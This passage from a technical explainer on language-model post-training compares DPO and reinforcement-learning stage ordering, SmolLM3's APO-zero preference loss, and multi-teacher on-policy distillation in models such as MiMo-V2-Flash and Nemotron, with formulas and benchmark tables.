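Putting chat last gave the best AlpacaEval score but more than erased the model's gains in mathematics. Putting chat first kept most of those gains, and the chat scores rose during the second stage. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect this rise occurred because AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard include some mathematics and coding prompts. Olmo 3.1 Think, by contrast, lost all of DPO's gain in chat during long reinforcement learning.

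On this evidence, the order that Meta and Mistral use is riskier. But the second stage here used 100,000 chat prompts, whereas Meta describes its final DPO as light. A short preference stage at the end may be enough to improve a model's conversational style without undoing its reasoning. Mistral shows the effect of its final step only on chat benchmarks, so it is unknown whether that step harms mathematics. In the same experiment, training on both tasks at once avoided the problem but gave slightly lower chat scores than either sequence.

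### SmolLM3: no reinforcement learning

SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face released in July 2025, has one mode for long reasoning and another for direct answers. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes SFT, then a variant of DPO, and then a final merge of checkpoints. The team used Tülu 3's preference pairs for the direct-answer mode. For the reasoning mode, it generated pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, which also later supplied pairs for Olmo 3.

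The variant is anchored preference optimisation (APO), in the form known as APO-zero. Its loss treats the two answers separately:

L = 1 − σ(βΔ(chosen)) + σ(βΔ(rejected))

In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, DPO gave the same loss to two outcomes. In the first, the log-probability of the chosen answer fell by 10 and that of the rejected answer fell by 30. In the second, the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 20 and the rejected answer's stayed the same. At β = 0.1, APO-zero gives the first outcome a loss of 0.78 and the second a loss of 0.62. It therefore favours making the chosen answer more likely in absolute terms, which should guard against likelihood displacement.

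In an early test, APO-zero raised the IFEval score by 15 to 20 points over the SFT checkpoint, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*. The preference pairs in that test were about following instructions, which IFEval measures, so the figure is a best case. DPO barely changed the IFEval score for Olmo 3 Instruct.

The playbook also reports that β values below 0.1 left the model worse than it was after SFT. It describes a low β as keeping the model near the reference model, so it treats this result as a reason to follow the preference data more closely. Under the usual convention, a low β lets the model move further from the reference model, and the result suggests that the model had moved too far.

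Some flaws in tone came from SFT and needed better SFT data. In earlier work on the SmolLM series, a model trained on a science-heavy dataset answered "How are you?" with equations. The team fixed this with a small set of everyday conversations.

Hugging Face skipped reinforcement learning mainly for lack of time, and because the model already led its size class. It later tried GRPO on mathematics problems in the direct-answer mode. The reward rose, but the answers grew longer and filled with "Wait" and repeated checks. Because nothing in the reward favoured brevity, training had made the direct-answer mode behave like the reasoning mode. Hugging Face then added a penalty that starts at zero and falls to −1 as an answer approaches a maximum length. With the penalty set at 2,500 to 3,000 tokens, answer length stayed under control and the model still scored nearly twice as high on AIME 2025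 as it had after APO. Training both modes together remained unstable.

### Many teachers, one student

Developers training a model for mathematics, coding, web search and conversation often find that improving one skill damages another. The recipe that spread in 2026, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), trains a separate specialist for each skill and then combines them. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, calls it the emerging version of post-training.

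The Chinese company Xiaomi described the method in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters, of which it uses 15 billion for each token. After SFT, Xiaomi trained a set of teachers with reinforcement learning, each on its own area, such as coding, search, mathematics or safety. The student then wrote answers to prompts from all the areas, and the teacher for the relevant area scored every token:

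Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that this is GRPO with a different advantage. GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole answer, whereas this method assigns one to each token. Suppose the student opens half its replies with "Great", as in "Great question!", and the teacher gives that word a probability of 5%. Its advantage is log(0.05/0.5) = −2.3, so training discourages the compliment. If the teacher is about as likely as the student to write the good explanation that follows, the tokens in that explanation have advantages near zero and training leaves them mostly unchanged. By default, Xiaomi adds a second term that rewards the answer as a whole, which lets the student surpass its teachers.

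MOPD can pass on what a teacher learned from preferences. Averaged over the student's answers, the first formula is minus the KL divergence between student and teacher, so training brings the student closer to the teacher. Suppose that the teacher is the ideal policy for some reward r, π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, as in the derivation of DPO. Then

KL(π ‖ π_teacher) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (average of r)/β + log Z

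Minimising this is the same as maximising the average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the RLHF objective. In the ideal case, a student that learns from a preference-trained teacher is therefore optimised for the same objective as it would be under RLHF or DPO. The student needs no preference pairs, but training the teacher required them or another form of preference feedback.

Developers vary the details. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 learns from more than ten teachers, and its training compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not just the token the student wrote. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a November report on a model for engineering work, describes four teachers and a comparison limited to each teacher's 32 most likely tokens, with the rest grouped together. It also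 reverses the direction of the KL divergence that Xiaomi uses, so the largest penalties are for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher is likely to produce, rather than for producing tokens the teacher is unlikely to produce.

### Where tone comes in

NVIDIA's reports show preference training moving from a separate stage of the main pipeline into the training of a teacher model. In April 2026, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) still used a separate RLHF stage, after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, to improve instruction following, robustness and "overall interaction quality". In June, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) rebuilt the pipeline around MOPD. By October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) listed an "alignment (RLHF)" teacher for the Super model alongside specialists in other areas. That teacher was used for 20% of the prompts in one mix and 30% in another. The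 Super model therefore gets at least part of its conversational manner from a teacher that had a preference stage.

MiMo-V2-Flash has no DPO stage and no such teacher for chat. Preferences enter through reinforcement learning, where a judge model scores helpfulness and safety against detailed criteria and a reference answer. SFT also contributes, because Xiaomi's own specialised models wrote the SFT answers. The scores before and after MOPD show how conversation fared:

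| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (the student itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

In mathematics and coding, the student roughly matched its best teacher. In both chat tests, no specialist was better than the student, so the best available teacher was an earlier version of the student. The creative writing score then fell by 3.9 points, the largest drop among the twelve benchmarks that Xiaomi reports, and only one other score fell. These are single figures without error margins, but the pattern is consistent with how MOPD works, since it can only pass on a style that some teacher has.

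A frozen copy of the student can serve as a teacher for such prompts. Its advantage is zero at first and penalises the student only once the student has drifted from the copy, which limits further drift. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* describes this use in a later model, MiMo-V2.5, and NVIDIA sends 5% or 10% of prompts to a similar "self-anchor". NVIDIA also found that some benchmarks peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined, so when training stops can favour one skill over another.

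### Is offline DPO still worth running?

One view is that offline DPO was a substitute for reinforcement learning that needed fewer resources, useful while few teams could run reinforcement learning itself. Lanchantin and colleagues' results support this view, as do the largest developers' recipes. Hugging Face, which used offline pairs to build SmolLM3, agrees that a model eventually stops learning from a fixed dataset.

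The other view is that DPO is worth keeping because it is reliable and takes little compute. For Tülu 3, DPO took a fraction of the computing time that PPO did. SmolLM3 led its class with nothing more advanced. Microsoft's small Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning kept DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 43.3 to 50.0 after DPO and to 57.5 after reinforcement learning, so DPO supplied nearly half of the combined gain. Hugging Face considers reinforcement learning best suited to models above about 20 billion parameters, and recommends online DPO at any size where preference labels are cheap.

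The two views mostly apply to teams with different budgets. A laboratory that already runs large-scale reinforcement learning can generate fresh answers with little extra effort, so a fixed set of pairs is hard to justify. A small team gets much of the benefit from a set of pairs it can download. Semi-online DPO is a middle option, in which the team generates answers in large batches and then trains on them.

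Distillation is a more serious competitor for small teams. The playbook cites Qwen results in which a small model scored 67.6 on AIME 2024 after 17,920 GPU-hours of further training with reinforcement learning, and 74.4 after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation from a larger model. The method usually requires the teacher and student to share a tokenizer, although Hugging Face has developed a version that does not.

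Mistral compared two internal versions of a larger model as distillation teachers for SFT, one with preference training and one without. Students of the preference-trained teacher were always substantially better, and they kept that advantage after their own preference training.
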